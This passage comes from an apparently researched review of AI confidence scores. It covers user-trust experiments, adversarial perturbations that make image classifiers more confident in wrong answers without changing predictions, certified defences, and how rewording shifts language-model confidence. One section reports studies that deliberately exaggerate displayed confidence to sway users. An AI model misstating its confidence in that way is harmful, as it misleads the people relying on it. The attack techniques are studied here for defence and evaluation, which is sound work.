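| 70% (accurate on average) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Miscalibration in either direction reduced the benefit of the advice by nearly half. Most people in the two miscalibrated groups thought the scores were about right, and their stated trust in the AI didn't differ significantly from the calibrated group's. This experiment is better evidence that miscalibration does harm than the puzzle experiment, because each person used a system that was consistently overconfident, underconfident or calibrated.

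In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues told people during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, showed them whether each answer was right and summarised the AI's performance. About three-quarters of people in the miscalibrated groups now recognised the miscalibration. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, even when it was underconfident and therefore better than its scores implied. They rejected more good advice, and their decisions were no better overall. People seem to have taken the inaccurate scores as a sign that the AI was bad at the task.

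In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found that correcting miscalibrated scores had little effect in two tasks, one on rain forecasts and one on loans. In the rain task, 150 people saw 20 forecasts each and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. In both tasks, participants learned the real outcome each time and rated their trust in the system.

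The researchers corrected the probabilities with isotonic regression, which can raise or lower scores by any amount as long as they stay in the same order. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Stated trust and the correlation between the predictions and people's decisions hardly changed. This isn't very surprising, because the original scores were only moderately wrong and participants, who saw 20 cases each, had little chance of noticing the difference.

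Nizri and colleagues then made a further correction for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of decisions under risk, people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. Its standard formula for the perceived value of a probability p is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

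With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers took from a survey of Americans, people perceive a displayed 90% as 79% and a displayed 10% as 17%. To make people perceive 90%, a system would have to display about 97%. The researchers used an approximate formula that adjusts high scores even more, turning 90% into 99.8%.

In both tasks, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely after this correction than with calibration alone. Stated trust still didn't change. It was clearly lower only for a fifth version of the system, which showed similar probabilities but had random outcomes.

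A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and Nizri and colleagues don't report whether people cancelled the right activities or approved the right loans. More extreme numbers may simply have been easier to translate into a five-point rating. The corrected scores were also no longer calibrated, so someone who took "97%" literally would expect 3 errors in 100 and get 10.

### After a run of confident errors

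A few miscalibrated scores can affect how people use a system long after the scores have improved. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions were about invented events, so nobody could look up the answers.

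One group saw ordinary scores throughout. For a second group, the 11th to 15th answers were all wrong but had scores between 70% and 100%. The second group bet an average of 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% for the first group. A third group instead saw five right answers with scores between 10% and 40%, and their bets also fell, but by less than the second group's.

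The ordinary scores, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as calibrated, were more informative than calibration alone implies. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones had scores between 20% and 55%, so any answer scored above 55% was right. Someone who knew this pattern could judge about 91% of the answers correctly, and the group that saw ordinary scores came close to that. The five confident errors broke this rule, which had always held until then. That may have made them more damaging than they would have been if people had already expected the system to make occasional confident mistakes.

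The researchers measure trust by the size of the bet. But participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet shows that they were unsure of their judgement about the AI, not necessarily that they expected it to be wrong.

In a follow-up, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from none to nine and measured what happened afterwards:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
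|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

People who saw five errors largely relearned what the scores meant, and eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who saw none. But they kept betting less, so they earned less. This caution would be sensible if confident errors might return, but in the experiment they never did.

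The loss of trust also spread between topics. When only the maths questions or only the trivia questions had confident errors, users bet less on both types, with the larger drop on the affected type. The same could happen with a chatbot that people use for many unrelated tasks.

### Learning to correct a biased score

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied whether people can learn to correct for a consistently biased confidence score. Its 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then stated which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, and participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score was informative. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether their judgement was correct.

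The AI was right half the time for all four groups, but each group saw different confidence scores. In the overconfident version, for example, an answer was more likely right than wrong only if its score was above about 75%. In the reversed version, a high score meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Scores | Point at which right and wrong are equally likely | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
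|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 50% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw overconfident or underconfident scores ended up doing as well as those who saw standard scores. People who saw reversed scores struggled much more, and 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

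Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If c is the displayed score and v is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the user's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly the user responds to the score. With b = 0 and w = 1, the user takes every score at face value. After each trial, the user compares the estimate v with what happened and adjusts b and w. For example, an unexpected error lowers b, and b changes more when the outcome is more surprising.

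At the start, the average participant treated a score of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. By the end, people in the overconfident group treated the same score as about a 13% chance, and those in the underconfident group treated it as about 92%. With reversed scores, participants needed a negative w to read the scores correctly. Those who learned to do this reached a negative w, while the rest ended up with w near zero, which means they had stopped using the score.

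Conditions in this experiment were very favourable. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal judge could have been right 97% of the time. Participants also got immediate feedback on every answer, had nothing else to attend to and had no opinion of their own to defend. Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment lacked some of these advantages, which may be why its participants rejected good advice after learning that the scores were biased.

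Without feedback, people may not notice even that a system is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with language models that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answers, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't learn the correct answers, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%. The models didn't show confidence scores, but users who can't tell that a system is always wrong are unlikely to notice that it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

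Feedback can also have less effect than its designers intend. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that it may leave people's beliefs unchanged, change them too little, or change them without affecting how much people rely on the system.

### Why erratic scores are harder to correct

Users can learn to correct for a steady bias because the same score always corresponds to the same chance of being right. Suppose a system shows 90% on answers that each have a 70% chance of being right. A user who sees enough results can learn to read "90%" as 70%, which is a good estimate for every such answer.

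Suppose a second system also shows 90% on answers that are right 70% of the time overall, but half of those answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 45% chance. The user will again learn to read "90%" as 70%, which is correct on average but 25 points too low for half the answers and 25 points too high for the others. More feedback about the scores won't help because, like recalibration, it can't separate answers with the same score. In Li and Steyvers's model, b and w can change how the user reads a score of 90%, but the user will still read it the same way for every answer.

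Users might do better with a clue besides the score. If the weaker answers were all about maths, users could learn to doubt a score of 90% on maths questions, much as Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants lowered their bets most for the affected question type. There may be no such clue if the score depends on an irrelevant detail. In the income case, the user sees either 90% or 77% and cannot tell that one hour of work made the difference.

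If a bias changes over time, users may learn to correct for it only after the correction is out of date. This happened to the people who kept making small bets after the confident errors had stopped.

None of these experiments directly tested whether people can learn to use erratic scores when they get feedback, so this argument is an inference from how the learning seems to work. The puzzle experiment had something close to erratic labels, but its participants apparently weren't told which answers were right. The best response to a very erratic score would be to ignore it. Some participants stopped using reversed scores, which suggests that some people might learn to ignore erratic ones too.

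### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give too little weight to good advice, making the advice look more confident could improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that it sometimes does. They tested four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then adjust their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated (expected calibration error 0.074).

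The researchers used data from earlier participants to build a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve final answers. With A as the log odds of the original score, they considered displays of the form

$$\text{displayed score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the score unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 50% becomes 73%, 77% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 96%. The best setting for their data had a large β, so even the least certain advice came with a fairly high confidence score.

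Exaggerating the scores improved people's accuracy and made them more confident in right answers on nearly all the tasks. Among new participants in the UK, who did only the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with exaggerated scores than with the original ones.

The advice was much more accurate than the participants, so even indiscriminate switching to it raises accuracy, which makes the result less paradoxical. For paintings, participants were right 64% of the time on their own and the advice was right 90% of the time, so switching in an extra 10% of disagreements would add 2.6 points. For incomes, the figures were 70% and 78%, so the same change would add only 0.8 points.

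A smaller experiment on the painting task suggests that the gain came from greater reliance on the advice in general. Final accuracy was 79.2% with the original scores, 82.7% with exaggerated scores, and 81.5% when every piece of advice had the same very high confidence, so that the scores couldn't help anyone decide which advice to doubt. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people. Participants knew only that the advice was about 80% accurate, but they would have scored 90% by following all of it. Telling them how accurate the advice was for paintings, and that they would do better to follow it, might therefore have improved accuracy more without misstating anything.

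Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They note that they didn't test experts or study how people's responses change over time. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that the scores were too high. Users might discover this in practice, and Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that they would then rely on the system less for some time. The lack of feedback is why Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two studies.

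Fregosi and colleagues add that exaggerated confidence could make people follow wrong advice when the stakes are high. Exaggeration can backfire even when users get no feedback. In Li and colleagues' study, people adopted more of an overconfident AI's advice, but enough of the extra advice was wrong that they gained less than people who saw accurate scores. Exaggeration also keeps users from deciding for themselves when to check the advice. A doctor who wants to check every diagnosis below 90% can't do so if the system displays 77% as 90%.

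### What people believe when they can't see the score

Chatbots usually give an answer and an explanation without a score, so people have to judge from the wording how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

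Some participants saw the models' normal explanations. Others saw versions that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then selected the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. The table compares the models' scores with people's estimates (a lower ECE and a higher AUROC are better):

| Model and measure | Model's own scores | People's estimates, normal wording | People's estimates, matched wording |
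|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o (small), ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small), AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When explanations were worded normally, people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' scores contained much more information than the explanations conveyed. Longer explanations increased confidence but didn't help with recognising errors, so people seem to have treated length as a sign of quality.

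Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed much of the gap. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" using the same data they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 0.20 and AUROC averaged 0.65 over all possible cutoffs, which is still better than with normal wording.

Although matched wording improved participants' estimates, it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants gave these answers after reading the model's, and most knew too little about the subjects to improve on it. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Outside the experiment, someone who doubted an answer could look it up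 or ask an expert, so a warning that the model is unsure could be more useful than it was here.

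## How small input changes shift a classifier's confidence

A classifier's confidence scores are more erratic when small changes to the input can move its margin m further. The margin is 2.2 at a score of 90% and zero at the point where the prediction flips.

### Why the score moves before the answer does

With two classes, the rate at which the score p changes with the margin is

$$\frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p)$$

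This slope is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. If the margin falls by 0.1, a score of 90% drops by about 0.9 percentage points. The slope changes over larger shifts, so it is easier to use the odds. Raising the margin by d multiplies the odds by e^d.

In a linear model, the margin is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If no feature changes by more than ε, the margin can shift by at most

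$$|\Delta m| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where w_i is the weight of feature i. The shift is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful.

Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, so the absolute weights add up to 10. Changing every feature by up to 0.1 can shift the margin by up to 1.0. A score that starts at 90% could then fall to 77% or rise to 96%. Changing the predicted class would take a shift of more than 2.2, so at least some features would have to change by more than 0.22. A change of 0.1 is less than half that size, but it can more than double the stated chance of error, from 10% to 23%, without changing the predicted class. No single feature accounts for the drop, because each one contributes only 0.001 to the shift.

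Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each feature went up or down by 0.1 at random, the margin would typically shift by 0.1 × 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.03, and the score by about 0.3 percentage points. The worst-case margin shift is about 30 times as large, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of features.

The income example must work differently, because only one of its eight attributes changes. In a linear model, hours worked would need a weight of −1 for an extra hour to lower the margin by 1.0. Five extra hours would then cut the probability of "over $50,000" from 90% to 6%, which no sensible income model would do. A model built from decision trees could produce the drop more easily. If one of its trees separates people who work up to 40 hours from those who work more, the margin can drop at the 41st hour and stay the same at the 42nd.

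### How far this applies to deep networks

Over very small input changes, a deep network's margin behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Replacing the weights in the formula above with the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with each input value, gives an estimate of the largest possible shift.

This is only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the input changes. A guaranteed limit on the change in confidence would require the steepest gradient across all inputs that the allowed changes could produce. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that quick methods of bounding the gradient give limits far above the true value, while more accurate methods require too much computation for modern networks.

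A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so changes too faint to see can still add up to a large shift in the margin. The top score can also fall further without changing the predicted class when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the leading class can stay ahead with just over 0.1%, whereas with two it needs more than 50%.

### Networks that are surer of their mistakes

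In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made small changes to photographs so that networks became more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They moved correctly classified photographs towards the boundary with another class, which lowered their confidence scores, and moved misclassified photographs away from the boundary, which raised theirs. No photograph crossed a boundary, so accuracy stayed the same. After the changes, one network gave a higher confidence score to a pair of binoculars it misclassified as a tank than to a tank it classified correctly.

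To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv took a network's most confident predictions, calculated how many were wrong, and averaged this error rate over every possible cutoff. Useful scores keep the average well below the network's overall error rate, and random scores make the two about equal. The table gives this average for perturbations of two sizes, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1:

| Source of the score | No change | Changes up to 0.0005 | Changes up to 0.005 |
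|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 network | 7% | 27% | 56% |
| Average of ten ResNet-50 networks | 6% | 13% | 51% |
| One MobileNetV2 network | 9% | 38% | 62% |
| The same network with dropout, 30 runs | 9% | 34% | 62% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run, and the score depends on the combined results.

The single ResNet-50 was wrong on 24% of all the photographs, so an average of 56% is much worse than random scores would give. It is close to the worst possible value, about 58%, which would occur only if every wrong answer had a higher score than every right one. Another network, EfficientNetB0, was wrong on nearly all of the most confident 20% of its predictions. Someone who accepted only those answers would have been wrong far more often than someone who ignored the scores.

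Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart, so saving a picture would round away most changes of 0.0005. Changes of 0.005 are slightly larger than the gap between levels and could survive, though they would be practically invisible.

Averaging ten networks protected well against the smaller changes but little against the larger ones. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately altered images, had a similar effect. At a change size of 0.0005, it cut EfficientNetB0's error measure from 29% to 14%, but at 0.005 it made no real difference. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that such training doesn't help significantly, which seems too pessimistic about the smallest changes.

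These are worst-case results. Galil and El-Yaniv knew the right answer for each photograph, and for the figures above they also had full access to the network. When they could see only the network's predicted labels and had to design the changes on other networks, changes of up to 0.005 raised the measure for EfficientNetB0 from 7% to 19%. With full access, changes of the same size raised it to 55%.

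### Four ways to distort a set of scores

Obadinma and colleagues compared four kinds of distortion, all of which left the predicted classes unchanged. They lowered every score, raised every score, lowered the scores of right answers while raising those of wrong ones, or moved each score towards a random target. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, for ResNet-50 networks on three sets of images:

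| Images | Accuracy | Original | All lowered | All raised | Right lowered, wrong raised | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 88% | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of objects | 97% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Traffic signs | 97% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Raising every score to about 99% leaves the scores too close together to help anyone find the 3% of predictions that are wrong. Calibration error alone would not reveal this damage. The networks were right 97% of the time, so the raised scores were nearly accurate on average, and for the photographs of objects the calibration error even fell.

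Lowering scores also took less effort than raising them, as the slope formula would suggest. Lowering a score from 90% to 80% takes a change of 0.8 in the margin, while raising it from 90% to 99% takes 2.4. For the small photographs, the researchers queried the network about 9 times on average to lower a score from 90% to 80%, and about 37 times to raise it to 99%.

Obadinma and colleagues also worked out the worst calibration error that is possible without changing any answers. Let q be the network's accuracy and K the number of classes. The worst case gives every wrong answer a score of 100% and every right answer the lowest score that keeps its class in front, which is just above 1/K. The gap between score and outcome is then 1 for wrong answers and almost 1 − 1/K for right ones. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives

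$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

With an accuracy of 90% and ten classes, this limit is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 0.91. With two classes and the same accuracy, it is 0.55. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so small perturbations may produce values far below it. For the small photographs, the limit is 0.99, well above the 0.61 that the researchers reached.

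Methods for detecting deliberately altered images worked less well on perturbations that shifted confidence scores than on ones meant to change the answer. On the small photographs, one detector's AUROC (the chance of ranking an altered image above a clean one) was 1.00 for answer-changing perturbations, 0.71 for those that lowered scores, and 0.52, close to chance, for those that raised them. Another detector did better on the score-lowering and score-raising perturbations, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.78.

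Defences had mixed results. With temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the calibration error on the small photographs was 0.03 before the attack and 0.64 after it. With adversarial training, the error after the attack was 0.43, but accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. The researchers' method, compression scaling, had the lowest error after the attack, at 0.22. It moves low scores into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. This brings the average score closer to the accuracy, but it appears to keep the scores in the same order. If so, wrong answers that the attack had placed above right ones would stay there, and a user who checks the lowest-scoring answers first would still check those right answers before the wrong ones.

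### Ordinary noise, blur and compression

Most images change for ordinary reasons, such as a shaky hand, a different scanner or file compression. Nobody chooses these changes to do the most harm, so worst-case results don't show how often they shift a confidence score. The calculation for random changes doesn't show this either, because it assumes that every input value changes independently. Blur and compression alter neighbouring pixels together, and the effects of those changes may not cancel out, so researchers have to measure them directly.

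In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 encoders (pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features) on medical images. They trained a logistic regression on each encoder's features, so the last step was a linear model like the one above. They then blurred, compressed and cropped the images, reduced their contrast and added scanner-like noise, each at three strengths.

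Calibration worsened much more on some types of image than on others. On photographs of the eye, one encoder's expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.13 on average and by 0.42 in the worst condition. On skin images, the ECE of two of the strongest encoders rose by 0.11 and 0.09, although they still distinguished the skin conditions well. On chest X-rays, ECE rose by at most 0.04. Part of that difference may come from how ECE was measured, since the X-ray figure is an average over 14 findings and the others are based on the score for a single predicted class.

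A fall in accuracy does not reliably indicate how much calibration has worsened. Across the 43 combinations of encoder and image type, loss of calibration correlated only moderately (0.63) with loss of the ability to tell classes apart. A hospital that checked only whether diagnoses remained accurate on blurred images could miss a serious problem with the confidence scores.

*COD10K-C* (2026) tested a different task, finding camouflaged objects in photographs, and the effects were smaller. Ordinary corruptions raised one model's calibration error from 0.024 to 0.039 and another's from 0.029 to 0.035. The models mark which parts of a picture belong to the object, so large areas of easy background may keep the average error low.

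When blur or poor contrast removes information the network needs, its confidence score should fall by about as much as its accuracy. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but the network is more likely to get it wrong, so a score that stayed at 90% would be stable but too high.

Scores do fall on degraded photographs, but not reliably enough. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) examines a method that lists every class whose score passes a threshold, with thresholds set on clean photographs. If no class passes, the list is empty, which at least warns the user. The table shows what happened when the photographs were altered, at the middle and highest of five strengths:

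| Change | Right class listed | Only wrong classes listed | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, middle | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Brightness, highest | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Contrast, middle | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| Contrast, highest | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Blur, middle | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Blur, highest | 23% | 27% | 50% |

With the strongest contrast change, about three-quarters of the photographs got no answer. With blur, roughly a quarter got only wrong answers, and the user had no warning. These changes are large and easily visible, so the results don't apply to faint changes.

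Ovadia and colleagues' results showed that recalibrating on clean images may not fix the problem. Lin and colleagues found that recalibration reduced calibration errors on unaltered medical images by 54% to 77%. But in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite image classifiers, large errors remained after recalibration when clouds covered part of the scene. Choosing the most accurate model wouldn't have solved this either. Under severe sensor noise, a model's accuracy rank had almost no relation to its calibration rank.

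All these figures are averages over many images, so a user can't learn from them how often mild compression moves an individual score by, say, ten points. A developer could find out by compressing a sample of typical images and comparing each image's score before and after.

### Guaranteed limits on a score

Testing can miss a harmful perturbation, so some researchers try to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a score too much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) developed an early method in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. They add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each and use the average score. Changing the original image slightly produces a distribution of noisy copies that largely overlaps with the old one, so the average can't change much.

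The size of a perturbation here is its length R, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If p is the average score and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the new average p′ must satisfy

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; p' \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With an average score of 90% and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the average only to somewhere between 81% and 95%. For length 0.25, the range is 61% to 99%.

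These limits allow for the worst pattern of scores that would give the same average. Kumar and colleagues get narrower limits by using the full spread of scores among the noisy copies. For example, if every possible noisy copy scored 55%, the average would stay at 55% however far the image moved, but the formula above would still allow it to change.

The main drawback is computing time. The method has to estimate the true average from a finite number of copies and allow for error. For the basic formula, this allowance is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 copies and 0.6 with 100,000. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, for a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability. At that number, a network that processes 1,000 copies a second would need 100 seconds per image. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged score, so a product that displays the network's ordinary score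 doesn't benefit from it.

The perturbations it covers are very small. In a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, a perturbation of length 0.25 spread evenly changes each value by only about 0.0006. That length includes the smaller of Galil and El-Yaniv's perturbations but not the larger. Adding 0.01 to every value would make the picture only very slightly brighter, yet that change has a length of about 3.9. So limits at these lengths protect against some deliberate tampering but guarantee nothing about ordinary changes in lighting, focus or compression.

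A guaranteed range can also misstate how likely an answer is to be correct. If a score is guaranteed to stay between 81% and 95%, but answers with such scores are correct only 60% of the time, the score is stable but badly miscalibrated. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee calibration.

### Guaranteed limits on calibration

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) extended the approach from single scores to whole sets of answers. They first showed that changing each pixel value by at most two brightness levels could raise a ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet from 0.04 to 0.47 without changing any predicted class.

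Their limit on the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, is exact once the method has guaranteed each answer and put limits on its score. The worst case puts every right answer at its lower limit l and every wrong answer at its upper limit u:

$$\text{worst Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\right]$$

If ten answers all have a score of 90% and nine are right, the Brier score is 0.09. It can't rise above about 0.12 if each score can move only between 81% and 95%.

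Calibration error is harder to limit, because a score that changes may also move to another bin, and the worst combination of changes depends on all the answers together. Emde and colleagues search for that combination numerically. Their search found larger errors than two simpler methods, but it could still miss the worst case, so the result isn't a guarantee. The table gives the largest errors they found for small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows results for the better of two training methods they designed to protect calibration.

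| Length of perturbation | Answers guaranteed right | Largest error, adversarial training | Largest error, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

These photographs have only about 3,000 pixel values, so a change of length 0.20, spread evenly, shifts each value by slightly less than one brightness level. Even with changes this small, the scores could be wrong by 28 percentage points on average. The errors also cover only answers that the method could guarantee wouldn't change, which leaves out the images closest to a decision boundary. The special training helped mainly with larger changes, and it made little difference on ImageNet. It also doesn't remove the computation needed for the noisy copies, since Emde and colleagues also used 100,000 per image for their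 main limits.

Fillioux and colleagues' CalCErt works with an existing network and needs neither noisy copies nor retraining. For each bin of scores, it adds three quantities: the calibration error on clean images, an allowance for the limited number of images, and the perturbation length multiplied by the steepest gradient of the score among the images in the bin. The sum is meant to be the largest possible gap between the bin's score and its accuracy after a perturbation.

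The tests covered 11 medical image tasks, with perturbations of length 0.1. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled those used to set the limits, the actual error stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of bins for the main type of network. For two simpler methods, the figure was only 34% to 48%, but they used a measured error as the limit with no allowance for chance, so they would often fail even without a perturbation.

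A limit that fails in up to 10% of bins is a useful estimate, not a guarantee. The method measures the gradient only at the original image, and the gradient may be steeper nearby. Its allowance for the number of images also doesn't cover perturbations that change the predicted class. The limits were loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the actual error. With a limit of 0.4, answers with a score of 90% might be right only half the time.

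The limits held less often on the three tasks where the test images differed from those used to set them. With ResNet-18, they held in 23% to 57% of bins, depending on the type of perturbation. A hospital that set its limits on images from one scanner would therefore need to recheck them before using them with another.

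## How rewording shifts a language model's confidence

A pixel can change by 0.005, but even the smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character. Researchers who study language models therefore usually treat a change as small if it leaves the meaning, and so the right answer, the same. The change can be made in several places:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the question as short as possible | Provide an answer with minimal words for the question |
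| Question | What is the capital of Australia? | Which city is Australia's capital? |
| Spelling | What is the capital of Australia? | What is the captial of Australia? |
| Answer | Canberra | It's Canberra |

Suppose a user rewords a question and a chatbot still answers "Canberra", but its confidence score drops from 90% to 77%. The drop comes from the way the system produces its score. If the answer instead changes to "Sydney" with a score of 77%, the score now refers to a different claim, so there is good reason for it to change. Rewording can affect the answer, the way the system scores it, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

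A score that stays at 90% when the answer changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney" is also a problem. Only one of the two cities can be the capital, so if "Canberra" should get 90%, "Sydney" should get at most 10%.

### Measuring stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues measured these effects separately. They tested ten ways of computing a confidence score on 11 language models, all now old, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The models whose size is public have between 7 and 123 billion parameters. They could test only five of the methods on GPT-4o, the only commercial model.

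To study instructions, they put each question to a model with ten differently worded requests for a short answer. They compared scores only where the answer meant the same as the answer to the first instruction. If c is the score and SD the standard deviation, then over N questions

$$\text{prompt stability} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}\bigl(c \text{ for question } i \text{, across instructions}\bigr)$$

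To study answers, they kept one instruction and drew ten answers to each question with some randomness. GPT-4o sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning, and two people who checked a sample approved about 97% of its groupings. With A as the largest group for a question,

$$\text{answer stability} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}\bigl(c \text{ across the answers in } A_i\bigr)$$

The third measure compares the largest group with the smallest, B. Let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference in score between an answer from A and an answer from B. Then

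$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(A_i,B_i)-D(A_i,A_i)\bigr|$$

If a model answers "Canberra" eight times with a score of 90% and "Sydney" twice with 30%, the sensitivity for that question is 0.6. If all ten answers get 90%, the sensitivity is 0. Xia and colleagues call the first measure "robustness" and the second "stability".

The table shows the results for six of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models:

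| Source of the score | Prompt stability | Answer stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Classifier reading the internal state after the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
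| Classifier reading the internal state before the answer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The other four methods had stabilities of at least 0.98 and sensitivities of at most 0.04. Results on the other question sets were similar. The lowest stability anywhere was 0.86 and the highest sensitivity was 0.28.

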